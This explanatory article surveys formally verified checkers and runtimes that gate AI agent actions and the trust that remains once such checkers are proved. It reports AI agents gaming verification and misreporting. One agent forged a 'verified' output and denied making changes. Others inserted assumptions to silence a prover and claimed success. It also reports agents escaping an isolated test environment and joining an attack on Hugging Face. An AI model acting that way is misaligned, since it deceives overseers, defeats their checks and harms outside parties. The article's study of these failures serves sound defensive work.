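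Another case shows that a correct checker does not guarantee a correct conclusion. Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored a command to discard an assumption. Given a script that assumes *x* = 1, withdraws this and then assumes *x* = 2, it wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a proof that *x* cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's proved LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, which was valid for the formula that Sundance supplied. A warehouse checker has the same problem if it receives the wrong current state.

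### Speed and the level of proof

Philipp compared the running times of four LRAT checkers on 65 proofs, each between 10 megabytes and 4.6 gigabytes, though some comparisons used fewer proofs.

| Checker | Time compared with Philipp's on one thread | What has been proved |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp's Rust checker | 1 | Source code, including the parser |
| lrat-trim | About the same | Nothing |
| lrat-check | About 12 times as long | Nothing |
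| cake_lpr (29 proofs up to 150 MB) | About 8 times as long | Machine code |

With eight threads, Philipp's checker took 38% as long as lrat-trim. It can divide the work because the agents proved in Isabelle, and again in Verus, that most steps of a proof can be checked independently, and that the formula is unsatisfiable if every step passes its own check. When the checker encounters an unusual step, it switches to a slower method that goes through the proof in order.

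The comparison with lrat-trim suggests that a proof need not make a checker slow. The comparison with cake_lpr is less favourable than the factor of eight implies, because cake_lpr provides a stronger guarantee. Its proof is about machine code, whereas Philipp's theorem doesn't apply to the program that runs if the Rust compiler mistranslates his code. All timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work, and Philipp calls them indicative.

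### What the proofs missed

Even after the fast LRAT checker was proved sound, it could still be made to print the wrong verdict. The theorem covered the decision to accept or reject, but separate functions printed the result and ended the program. One test swapped the calls to those functions. Verus still verified the code, and the program printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected. All six deliberate alterations of this kind passed verification. The same could happen in a warehouse if `check` correctly returned false and the code that calls it moved the robots anyway.

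The agents fixed this by adding a precondition to the function that prints "verified", so that the program may call it only where Verus can prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. Verus then rejected all 23 altered versions the agents tried, including the original six. The few lines that do the printing still had no proof. In a later exercise, an agent told to attack the project changed one of those lines so that an outside setting could replace the verdict, and the program printed "s VERIFIED" for a rejected proof. The agent reported that it had created nothing. Philipp's tools now block any change to the files that contain this code.

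The parser for binary and floating-point formulas has neither a proof nor a second version to compare it with. A reviewer found no errors in it, but 15 of the 18 altered versions the reviewer made passed the agents' tests. Three were unsound. One of them confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", so the rest of the chain would have proved facts about the wrong formula. The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18 alterations.

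The specifications needed the most correction. To check part of Verus's work, the agents had to define in Isabelle the meaning of statements in AIR, one of Verus's internal languages. Independent AI reviewers examined this definition six times, and it failed four of the reviews. Each time, the program that used it had reported complete success. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed an input with an odd symbol that two parts of the system split up differently, which led both to accept a false claim. The steps of the proofs were correct, but the proofs were about a definition that did not match what Verus does.

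Philipp's reviewers and programmers were nearly all instances of the same AI model, so they may share blind spots, much as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. Isabelle and Verus catch a shared mistake in a proof, but not a shared misreading of what a specification should contain. Philipp acknowledges this and suggests using a second family of models.

As Philipp himself points out, the LRAT specification also requires only that accepted proofs be correct, so a checker with a hidden trigger that made it reject valid proofs would still satisfy the theorem. Only 14 worked examples and the performance tests show that the LRAT checker accepts valid proofs. For a SAT solver, a wrong rejection wastes a computation. In the corridor, a checker that wrongly rejected the move towards the charger could strand a robot that had enough power to get there, so a designer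 would want the completeness theorem as well.

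## How verified runtimes join the proof to the running code

A soundness theorem protects users only if it describes the program that runs. A *verified runtime* has machine-checked proofs about its enforcing code, not only about its design. Its developers can run the proved program, verify a model and test the running code against it, or verify the running program's source code directly.

### Running the proved program

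*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents an authorization system for AI agents in which a compiled Lean program checks every tool call. Some of the proofs are about companion models, but many are about the same functions that make the decisions at runtime. No programmer has to copy those functions into another language by hand.

In one of their examples, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The agent refers to stored values by name, so it cannot send the private report while claiming to send the summary. Each call goes through four steps:

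1. Python passes the proposed call to the Lean core, which keeps the state of the task.
2. The core looks up the values that the call would use. For a send, it checks that the text is public and came from the tool that strips out private fields, that the recipient is the address in the designated directory, and that the quota allows another send.
3. If every check passes, the core charges the quota, and only then does Python run the tool. If the tool fails, the core does not refund the quota.
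4. Python reports the result to the core, which records where it came from before the agent can use it.

For example, Lean has checked that the core accepts such a send only if the text came from the required tool, and that the core uses up a one-time approval before the tool runs.

Widening a permission that has a limited number of uses can block actions the policy used to allow. Suppose a policy allows one deletion of file B and, next on the list, one deletion of file A. The core counts each deletion against the first permission that fits, so an agent can delete A and then B. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the remaining permission does not cover B. The wider policy therefore blocks a legitimate workflow, and it also lets an agent delete A twice.

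Agenra can certify that a revision keeps every workflow that the old policy allowed. In the harder cases, untrusted Python code proposes a certificate, which is a table that pairs usage counts under the old policy with usage counts under the new one. Lean checks that the table contains the starting pair and that, from every pair in the table, any action the old policy allows is also allowed by the new policy and leads to a pair in the table. By induction, the result covers workflows of any length. No table can pass this check for the widened permission, because after A is gone the old policy still allows B and the new one does not.

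Shivakumar and colleagues tried this on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, of which 21 kept every existing workflow and 30 broke at least one. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. For 16 of the 21, it needed only a simple structural argument, such as that a quota had only gone up. The other five needed a table. The reference verdicts came from a separate program with its own rules for matching and charging permissions, so the test avoids the problem of shared functions. But the researchers acknowledge that their revisions are not a representative sample of the changes people make in practice.

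A certified revision can still be unsafe. If an administrator raises the quota for sending the report from one to two, every old workflow still works, and Agenra certifies the change even though the agent can now send the report twice.

To look for such violations, Agenra tries every sequence of calls, results and approvals up to a chosen length. The search runs the core's own functions but takes tool results from a supplied list instead of calling the real tools. Together, the functions and the list form a finite model, and Lean has checked a proof that the search reaches exactly the states this model can reach within the bound. A search limited to five events finds no violation in the report task, but Agenra labels the result "vacuous" instead of safe because delivering a report takes six events: reading the report, stripping it, looking up Alice, extracting her address, approving the send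 and sending.

With a quota of one, the search finds no violation in up to eight events. With a quota of two, it finds the second send, which the researchers confirmed by replaying the run on their tools. Searching to six events visited 66,575 nodes in 0.8 seconds, and searching to eight visited 12.3 million in 154 seconds. If the time kept growing at that rate, searching to ten would take about eight hours. The search can also miss violations if the supplied list leaves out anything the real tools might return.

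The code around the core has no proof. Python translates the policies, matches the agent's names to stored values, carries messages to and from Lean, and runs the tools. If it sent Alice's address to the core and a different address to the mail tool, the report would go to the wrong person even though every theorem still held. Python also enforces the boundary between the agent and the core, but this does not isolate arbitrary Python code in the same process. The Lean compiler and its runtime system are also part of the trusted base. Shivakumar and colleagues state that none of their results verifies the complete integration.

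Agenra's trials with language models also show that a proved core helps little when the policy is incomplete. Scripted attacks led an unguarded Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 tasks. Agenra reduced this to none, but so did an unproved guard that the researchers wrote by hand. When they replayed some captured calls, Agenra's original policy allowed five that the hand-written guard blocked, because the policy did not require the text to come from the tool that strips private fields. After the researchers added that rule, the core rejected all five.

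### From Coq to C

CertrBPF is an interpreter whose proof extends as far as its C source code. It runs small eBPF programs supplied by other people on RIOT, an operating system for small devices that often lack hardware to protect one program's memory from another. Before each memory access, the interpreter checks that the address lies in a region the program may use and that the program has permission for that read or write. It is a runtime checker whose "actions" are single instructions.

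CertrBPF's interpreter has three versions, and its developers proved a link between each version and the next. They wrote the first in Coq, in a form convenient for proofs, and proved that a program running in it can never access memory outside its own. They wrote the second in Coq too, but closer to C and without structures such as growing lists, and proved that it computes exactly the same function as the first. A tool then translated the second version into C. The developers did not want to trust the tool, so they read the C program back into Coq and proved that it behaves as the second version prescribes. This technique, called *translation validation*, checks one translation instead of proving that the translator is always right.

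The proof of memory isolation takes about 4,800 lines. The proof that links the Coq code to the C code takes 10,800, plus 4,400 lines of general machinery for reasoning about C. So joining the proof to the code took more work than proving the interpreter safe. Agenra avoids that work by trusting the Lean compiler.

The trusted base for the C code consists of Coq, the definition of C that the CompCert compiler uses, and the program that prints the C text. However, the developers compiled the code for their test devices with GCC, which is unverified. They chose options that make GCC treat arithmetic overflow as CompCert does, but the theorem does not cover the machine code that GCC produces. They also had to limit stack use, because the proof assumes that the stack never overflows. On all three types of device, the verified interpreter took up less program memory than the one it replaced, although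 it did not yet support calls to RIOT's services.

Other teams have accepted a larger trusted base to run proved code on such devices. In *From Rocq to Metal*, Bergeron and Gorna (2026) translate Rocq programs into Scheme and then into bytecode for a small virtual machine. They prove the application's logic in Rocq, but no proof yet shows that the bytecode behaves as the Rocq program does. Their programs fit in 50 kilobytes of memory, where code from an existing Rocq compiler sometimes ran out, but executed up to ten times as many instructions.

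### Testing the code against a proved model

Many developers would rather write production code in a language such as Rust, where they can use fast data structures and existing libraries. They can still prove a model correct and then compare the code with it by running both on the same inputs, which is called *differential testing*. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for writing access rules, pairs a Lean model with an engine in Rust. Its developers have proved, for instance, that in the model a matching rule that forbids a request always overrides the rules that permit it. They run both versions on randomly generated policies and requests and investigate every disagreement.

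The model supplies a much better reference verdict than a second program written by the same team, because the proof has ruled out many of the mistakes that both programs might share. The comparison's results still depend on how the inputs are chosen. A single test with an empty battery would expose the unsigned counter in the C version of the warehouse checker. But if the test program picks battery levels uniformly from all 32-bit numbers, 12 million tests have only about a 0.3% chance of including an empty battery. If it picks levels from 0 to 7, about one test in eight will have an empty battery.

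SoundGate, Khan's Rust checker, combines this kind of testing with several kinds of verification. Khan built it after finding that approval steps, cancellation and timeouts in popular agent frameworks did not reliably stop actions. An agent submits each external action under a run and a key, and SoundGate releases it, holds it until a person decides, or refuses it. Under Khan's invariant, SoundGate never records an action as both released and rejected, an action on hold has no decision yet, and a closed run keeps no records of individual actions.

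Khan used a different tool for each part of the argument:

- Verus proves the safety rules for a model in which operations arrive one at a time.
- TLC searches every order in which operations can arrive, for up to four runs with three keys each.
- TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+, proves the invariant for any number of runs and keys.
- Loom runs the deployed Rust code through every possible interleaving of two threads in three small scenarios.

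Only Loom works on the deployed code. In one of its scenarios, two people decide on the same held action at the same moment, and exactly one decision may release it.

TLC's largest search covered 74,805,201 states, which is 93⁴, because it included four independent runs with 93 possible states each. An open run with three keys has 4³ = 64 states, since each key can be unused, on hold, released or rejected. Cancelling a run drops anything on hold, which leaves three possibilities per key and adds 3³ = 27 states. A closed run keeps no records of its actions, so it adds only two states, depending on whether it was cancelled before it closed. Khan confirms that runs share no state, so searching four of them revealed little about the rules that searching one would not have shown. The TLAPS proof covers any number of runs.

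The comparison with the Rust code is more informative, because a programming mistake could make one run interfere with another even though the model keeps them apart. Khan wrote an executable copy of the Verus model and ran it alongside the deployed code. The 12 million random operations used only 48 combinations of run and key, so that the same actions would recur in awkward orders.

Khan also compared the model and the code exhaustively for a system with two runs and two keys. This system has 27² = 729 states and 20 possible operations: eight ways to submit an action (two runs, two keys, with or without a need for approval), eight ways to decide on one, two ways to cancel a run and two ways to close one. The model and the code matched on all 14,580 combinations of state and operation.

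To see whether these tests could fail, Khan introduced five faults into the code, for example by swapping "release" and "reject". The exhaustive comparison caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which matters only when somebody decides on an action at the same moment as somebody else cancels its run.

The checking also exposed two faults in the gate during development, both of which Khan fixed. A random test showed that an agent could resubmit an action that was on hold and mark it as needing no approval. The gate released it but left the old entry in place, so a later approval would have released it a second time. Model checking then showed that a late rejection could leave an action recorded as both released and rejected.

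Khan calls this "refinement evidence" and not a refinement proof, which would have to cover every sequence of operations. The exhaustive comparison establishes agreement for four combinations of run and key, and the random comparison samples longer histories with 48. Extending these results to thousands of combinations would require a cutoff theorem about the code, which nobody has proved, although one could argue that a gate that treats all runs and keys alike would behave the same way at that scale. The code keeps its records in hash tables from Rust's standard library, which reorganise themselves as they fill, so a fault in handling large tables would not show up with four entries. The comparison also relies on Khan's executable copy matching the model that Verus verified.

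Khan tried to check the deployed code more directly with Kani, which translates Rust programs into a form that CBMC can analyse. The attempt failed because CBMC has to unroll every loop, including those inside the hash tables, and the search became unmanageable before it reached the gate's own rules. A full proof with Verus would have faced a similar problem, since it would have needed a model of the standard library. The choice of data structure can therefore matter more than the number of lines when a designer wants a proof of the code. A warehouse checker that keeps two robot positions and a battery level in plain variables would be much easier for Kani to analyse.

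Messages to SoundGate also pass through code that neither the proofs nor the comparison covers. Khan sent the running server about 180,000 malformed inputs, such as random bytes, forged approvals and incomplete messages, and none caused a release. By the definition above, SoundGate is a carefully tested implementation of a verified design, and only partly a verified runtime.

A model written in Lean cannot always be run for comparison with the code used in practice. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor for teams of agents that decides, for example, whether an agent may merge a patch, given the test and security reports that have reached it so far. Lean has checked that the monitor's answer always agrees with the formal meaning of the rule. However, the Lean version represents each answer as a mathematical proposition,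 not as a value that a program computes. The proof does not cover the code that evaluates the rules in practice.

### Verifying the source

Developers don't need a separate model of the checker if they write the checker in a language with a built-in verifier, as Philipp's agents did with Verus. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) use Dafny to verify the layer of software between an AI agent and the outside world. Their example is PocketFlow, a minimal framework that represents an agent's workflow as a graph of steps.

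In Moon and Varshney's Dafny program, the call to the language model is a method with a return type but no body. The proof can rely only on the result being an action of the right type, so it has to cover every such action, whether the model's output is helpful, mistaken or adversarial. Moon and Varshney call this *havoc* semantics. The theorem `check_sound` likewise covers every action *a* and certificate *c*.

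PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules: the agent may read only files under a chosen folder, call only tools on a list, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof connects an abstract description of the system, which states what is safe, to an operational one, which describes how the framework handles each action. Dafny checks that every operational step corresponds to an abstract step with the same action, and that the safety of the abstract step carries over. By induction, no sequence of actions can produce an effect that breaks the rules. Further contracts tie the executable Dafny code to the operational description.

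The narrower the interface, the more useful the result. If the agent were permitted to run arbitrary shell commands, it could delete every file even if Dafny had verified the whole layer. The rules must also have the effect they appear to have. If the rule about files checked only whether a path begins with "/work/", it would allow "/work/../private", which is outside that folder.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Moon and Varshney took precautions against specifications that any code would satisfy. The model that wrote the safety property could not see the implementation, so it could not just describe what the code already did. The pipeline also altered each proof in ways that should break it, and rejected the specification if the altered proof still passed. Without the first precaution, in an experiment on an agent that retrieves documents, the AI model left empty a field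 that the safety rule was about, so the rule held trivially. The result still passed Dafny's verification and all the pipeline's quality tests.

Dafny then compiles the verified source into Python, which the theorem does not cover. The trusted base includes the Dafny compiler and the code that turns the language model's text into a typed action. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. The proof does not cover PocketFlow's original code. It also does not cover concurrency, which Khan treated as one of the main risks.

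| System | What runs | Proved | Tested | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenra | Lean core called from Python | Many of the core's own functions | Replays of workflows on local tools | Lean compiler and runtime, Python layer |
| CertrBPF | C code compiled with GCC | The C source | Speed and memory use | GCC, the definition of C, Coq |
| Cedar | Rust code | A Lean model | The Rust code against the model | Rust compiler and libraries |
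| SoundGate | Rust code | A model of its rules | The Rust code against the model, malformed messages | Rust compiler and libraries |
| PocketFlow in Dafny | Python compiled from Dafny | The Dafny source | The compiled Python | Dafny verifier and compiler, parser for model output |

CertrBPF's proof extends closest to the processor, but SoundGate's developer did more to test the program that runs. A team could combine proof with such testing, for instance by comparing the results of Agenra's compiled core with those of an independent program on millions of calls. Shivakumar and colleagues already compare the core with a second version in Python, on a smaller scale.

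### Tardygrada and the missing proof

Tesseract Academy describes Tardygrada, the C runtime to which it leaves the proof of the warehouse checker, as formally verified. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, is now funding Tardygrada through a project called "A Formally Verified Runtime for Trustworthy AI Agents", which runs from 1 October to 31 December 2026. Tesseract Academy's announcement describes a feasibility study of a different kind of checker, which breaks an agent's written output into statements, relates each one to an ontology, and rejects those that conflict with its rules. The study will test whether this works on real documents at the speed a production system needs. The announcement does not list a proof of the C code among the study's aims.

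The company stresses that the checks are deterministic, so the same input always gets the same result, and that every rejection comes with a reason people can inspect. Both are advantages over using a second language model as the checker, but neither makes the checker correct. The warehouse checker with a battery limit of −1 was also deterministic, and it accepted the same unsafe move every time.

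Proving a checker of written output would also differ from proving the warehouse gate, whose invariants are already exact. To check a document, the software must first translate sentences into logical statements, and no formal definition settles whether a translation is correct. Engineers could prove that the later steps find every conflict among the statements they receive, but they could not prove in the same way that those statements match the document's meaning. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from their method for a similar reason.

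Judging by its README, the public repository does not contain the missing proof either. The April 2026 copy of the README held by Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source software, gives benchmark scores for finding contradictions and for catching agents that did not do the work they claimed. On 891 real documents, Tardygrada found 64.8% of the contradictions. The tool may be useful, but it misses about a third of the contradictions, so it is far from the soundness a gate needs.

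The README mentions Coq once, when it lists Bythos, labelled "Coq BFT", among the works that Tardygrada builds on. BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance, which lets several copies of a system agree even when some of them fail or send false information. A Coq proof about such a protocol could support the part of Tardygrada that keeps copies of data. It would not show that Tardygrada's C code implements the protocol correctly, let alone prove anything about an action gate.

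Neither the company's announcements nor the README mentions a machine-checked proof of the C checker. One may exist unpublished or in a file the README doesn't describe, but judging by the public evidence, the proof is still only planned. The techniques for it are available. CertrBPF's developers also needed a small checker in C for a system that could not support a large runtime. Their interpreter handles a whole instruction set, while the warehouse gate needs only a next-state function and three tests.

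## What must still be trusted once the checker is proved

A warehouse with a proved checker can still have a collision. The theorems `check_sound` and `always_safe` guarantee that accepted actions lead to states satisfying `Safe`, provided that every action goes through the checker, the checker's input matches the true state, and it predicts the next state correctly. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, argue more generally that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere without eliminating it.

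### The specification

Two robots that swap places would collide halfway on a real floor, but the swap breaks none of the three invariants. The enumeration classifies it as safe because its reference verdicts come from the same invariants. Lean accepts `check_sound` because the theorem is stated only in terms of `Safe`. A larger grid would not reveal the problem, and neither would a reference that another programmer wrote from the same three invariants.

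No condition on the robots' current positions can exclude a swap, because the danger lies in the move. The missing rule has to compare the old state *s* with the new state *t*:

> for any two different robots *i* and *j*: it is not the case that *i* is in *t* where *j* was in *s* and *j* is in *t* where *i* was in *s*

The checker already has both states, so the extra test takes little computation and is easy to prove correct. The designer must also extend `always_safe` to cover every step of a run as well as every state.

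But somebody has to think of the rule first, and there may be other rules to think of. A robot can safely move into a cell that another is leaving if both start together, but if the front robot's wheels slip, the one behind runs into it. Whether to forbid such moves depends on the robots' size, brakes and timing, none of which appear in the grid model.

The best remedy is to compare the specification with outside evidence. Engineers can drive real robots through moves that the checker accepts. They can also ask warehouse staff for a list of dangerous situations, which would probably include two robots meeting head-on, and confirm that the checker rejects each one.

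Software can find some mistakes in a specification. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes Lean tools that search for values that make a theorem false, for example by trying integers from −10 to 10. The tools also detect theorems with contradictory premises, such as *x* < 0 and *x* > 0, which make a theorem true whatever it concludes. Neither test would reveal the missing rule about swaps, because `check_sound` is true and the three invariants are satisfiable.

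Another remedy is to have somebody else write a second specification and then try to prove the two equivalent. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits a Lean benchmark that compares AI-generated specifications with reference versions in this way, and finds 81 of the 161 entries flawed. In seven runs on flawed entries, the proof of equivalence succeeded anyway. Three of the generated specifications repeated the reference's mistake, and two reused its faulty helper definition. In the other two runs, both specifications were impossible to satisfy on some input.

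Direct review by AI models found more of the flaws. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the 81 flawed entries and Kimi flagged 62. However, the list of flaws was based on runs of a third model, Claude, so it may omit flaws that all three models tend to miss.

### Defects in fully proved code

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and proved security software in SPARK, in a project that preceded Philipp's work on SAT checkers. He used GPT-5.5 first and later Claude Opus 4.8. GNATprove, SPARK's verifier, proved all 49,280 *proof obligations* (the separate formulas it has to establish) for the 77,700 lines of code. The agents wrote about 75,900 of those lines, which account for 44,241 of the obligations, and a person wrote the one remaining component, a hash map.

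GNATprove proved that the code for the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange computes the intended function. For the network protocols and the encryption designed to resist quantum computers, it proved mainly that the code never overflows, reads outside an array or uses uninitialised data.

One defect was in FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest size. The code had no run-time errors and passed the official tests for the smallest size, but the tests for larger sizes exposed the mistake. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. However, GNATprove had checked FrodoKEM only for run-time errors, so it apparently never had to prove that the number of bits was right.

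Another defect was in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The standard derives each session key by hashing four values in the order *K*, *H*, *X*, session identifier, but the agent's code swapped *H* and *X*. This causes no run-time error, so GNATprove found nothing wrong. The initial handshake succeeded because it depends on *H* but not on the derived keys. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, they would presumably have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without trouble.

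The agents also weakened the proofs. When one agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that made GNATprove assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade this, but the agent then excluded pieces of code from verification instead. He could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as network socket handling, has to be outside SPARK. A designer who receives a proof from an AI agent should therefore ask for a list of everything it assumes. Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, including the placeholder that marks an unfinished proof.

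In the longer term, Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish specifications that a verifier can read. With a formal version of the SSH standard, the swapped values would have made a proof obligation fail. Warehouses have no such standard, so the designer has to write the specification.

### Actions that bypass the checker

Neither theorem covers a command that never reaches the checker. If the robots' manufacturer left a maintenance interface on the warehouse network and the agent finds it, the agent can drive the robots into each other while the checker gives correct verdicts on every action it receives.

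This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents in an isolated environment. The agents got out through the server that supplied their software packages, the only part of the environment with a route to the internet. Roughly 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim, citing OpenAI's report, write that the environment had passed its tests, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

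They also prove a limit on such tests. Imagine a program that tries a limited number of attacks on any system it is given and answers "no exploit" if they all fail. If it were wrong for only finitely many systems, adding a list of those exceptions would give a procedure that decides, for every possible system, whether an exploit exists. Turing's work on undecidability rules that out, so the program must be wrong for infinitely many systems, however cleverly an AI model chooses the attacks. An engineer may still be able to prove that one particular warehouse network has no second route to the motors.

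The most practical remedy is to make the other routes useless. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) gives only one component, the *effector*, credentials to change anything outside the agent. Before each change, the effector must also wait for a signed acknowledgement that the action is on record. In the warehouse, the motors could be built to obey only commands signed with a key that the agent cannot read. The maintenance interface would then be harmless unless it also held the key. The designer would no longer have to account for every network path, but would still have to trust the motor controllers to check signatures and the staff to protect the key.

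### Failure probabilities that nobody knows

Rhodes and Kang's system checks actions twice. A gateway allows or denies each action beforehand, and a validator later examines the record of the whole run. It confirms, for instance, that every recorded effect has a valid approval. They then limit the probability that an attacker breaks one of the system's guarantees and still produces a record that passes:

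> P(undetected violation) ≤ P(forged signature or hash collision) + ε(trace) + ε(inputs) + ε(clock)

With good cryptography, the first term is negligible. The other terms are probabilities of deployment failures: an action takes effect without entering the record, a step uses an undeclared input, or the recorder's clock runs backwards. The proof shows that every undetected violation involves at least one of the failures on the right, so the probability of an undetected violation is at most the sum of their probabilities.

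Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three deployment terms. If ε(trace) could be as high as 1, the inequality only limits a probability to at most 1, so nobody can use it to decide whether a system is safe enough. The terms would also be hard to estimate from past runs when there is an adversary, because an agent that has obtained the effector's key can bypass the gateway at any time, however rarely that happened before.

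The inequality is still useful as a checklist because it includes every kind of failure that can produce an undetected violation within the model. It also shows where extra effort is wasted. For example, if ε(trace) is 1%, stronger signatures cannot bring the bound below 1%. The argument about exclusive credentials replaces an unknown probability with conditions an auditor can inspect, such as who holds the key.

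However, the list covers less than a warehouse operator would want. It has no term for a gateway that approves the wrong action, because the guarantees require only that the action have an approval. A proof of the checker would address this omission. Rhodes and Kang also assume outright that nobody has compromised the gateway's or the recorder's signing keys, and they acknowledge that a contract can authorise harmful actions.

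Rhodes and Kang's validator rejected every attack in their tests, with 10,000 trials of each type. Some of these attacks were writes that lacked a gateway's approval but still appeared in the record. A write made with a stolen key might leave no entry for the validator to reject. Rhodes and Kang say the results "confirm the mechanism, not a security property".

### False and outdated readings

A checker can also apply its rule correctly to a wrong reading of the state. Suppose the battery meter can be off by one unit in either direction, and both robots propose to move, which uses two units in total. If the meter reads 2, the checker allows the move, but the true level may be 1, and the move would then take it to −1.

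The remedy is to check every state that the reading leaves possible. Let *R*(*r*) be the set of those states for a reading *r*. The checker accepts an action *a* only if next(*s*, *a*) is safe for every *s* in *R*(*r*). The soundness theorem then needs only the assumption that the true state is in *R*(*r*). In the example, both robots may move only if the reading is at least 3, so the checker will sometimes reject a safe move. The designer must also trust that the meter is never off by more than one unit.

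A correct reading can go out of date before the action takes effect. Suppose two copies of a payment checker protect the same account, which contains $10. Both read that balance, and each approves a $7 purchase. Each verdict is right for a $10 balance, but the two purchases leave the account at −$4.

In software, engineers can prevent this by making the check and the effect one indivisible operation, or by giving the account a version number that increases with every change. If the checker approves a purchase for version 41, the database carries it out only if the account is still at version 41. The first purchase changes the number, so the second needs a new check.

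Nobody can lock a warehouse floor this way. If 0.2 seconds pass between a camera image and a motor command, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second has moved 30 centimetres. The designer can reserve a cell for a robot until a sensor confirms it has left, and can leave a margin around each robot. This works for robots that follow the reservation system, but not for a person pushing a trolley through the same aisle.

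Rhodes and Kang's recorder stores the inputs to each step, so after an accident an auditor can inspect them and replay the gateway's decision. But if a faulty sensor produced the input, the replay will reproduce the same mistake.

### The code and hardware around the checker

Suppose the warehouse's sensor board sends a battery level of 1 as two bytes, 0 and 1, with the high byte first. A driver that expects the low byte first reads the level as 256. The checker then approves moves that will drain the battery, even though its proof is still valid.

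This kind of error occurs in practice. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers proved 245,000 lines of code in the language F* and translated them into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The result also depends on 1,800 lines of unproved C support code. Twice, the developers found errors in their specifications. More often, users found bugs in the support code, for example in the parts that handle byte order on machines the developers had not tested.

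Bhargavan reports a similar pattern in libcrux, a newer Rust library. One recent bug was in a fallback routine that his test machines never ran, and another was in an unproved wrapper around HACL* code. So far, nobody has found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Bhargavan is not a neutral observer, but he does admit that he wrote the faulty fallback routine.

The remedies are to keep the surrounding code small, prove the parser where possible, and test everything else on every type of machine that will run it.

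A checker compiled from Lean also depends on Lean's compiler and libraries. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof that exploits a function for cutting pieces out of text. Proofs in Lean normally use the function's mathematical definition, but compiled programs use a separate version, and the two could disagree. Lean also lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so somebody could prove two contradictory facts about the same expression, and anything follows from a contradiction.

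The problem was outside the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Mathematicians can avoid the problem by refusing proofs that rely on compiled code, but the designer of a compiled checker cannot, because the compiled version is what runs. If the checker used a function with this problem, a correct proof about its definition might not describe what the program does.

Hardware can fail too. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and turn a rejection into an acceptance. Safety-critical controllers often run the same program on two processors and stop if the results differ, which catches random faults but not a mistake in the program. A bumper switch that cuts a robot's power on contact doesn't depend on this software, so it also limits the damage from a missing rule or a false reading.

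### The regress argument

A sceptic might object that proving the checker in Lean only moves trust from 31 lines of Python to a much larger program, and that verifying Lean would require another program to check that proof.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, nanoda, an independent program for rechecking Lean proofs, also accepted it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report with a small example, according to their own account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

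It was one of several *soundness bugs* last summer, errors that let a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes from August, lists five, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Two of the five could make even comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, accept a false proof. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) adds three more from September, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with its internal models. In one of those, a 32-bit counter overflowed, as in the invented warehouse checker with an unsigned battery level.

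Program verifiers have errors too, and Philipp knew of three in the version of Verus he used. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in a solver that many verifiers rely on, which could invalidate proofs about programs for zero-knowledge certificates. For *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) ran three million random programs through Boogie, the verifier that Dafny builds on. Boogie failed to verify 65,332 of them, about 2%, even though they ran correctly. Such failures waste effort but do not certify unsafe code. The tests covered only a small part of Boogie's language, so they do not show that the rest is sound.

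#### Shared use

Designers can reply that one kernel checks many proofs. Thousands of people use Lean's kernel and have reason to report its errors, whereas a warehouse checker may have only one user. The kernel also finishes its work before the robots start moving. An attacker can send the checker millions of inputs, but can send something to the kernel only by supplying the proof.

But ordinary use provides little evidence about hostile proofs. The Lean Language Reference explains that Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input and do not matter to people who check only their own work. So the risk depends on who wrote the proof. An engineer who writes the short induction for `check_sound` is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. An AI agent that gets credit for every accepted proof has an incentive to find one, much as Philipp's agents found ways to silence GNATprove.

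#### Independent checkers

A second checker can catch a false proof that gets past the first. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaborative mathematics project in Lean, recommends independently written checkers to guard against kernel mistakes. Nanoda catches the known exploits of one of Selsam's three bugs, and another of the three affects only kernels built on Lean's runtime system.

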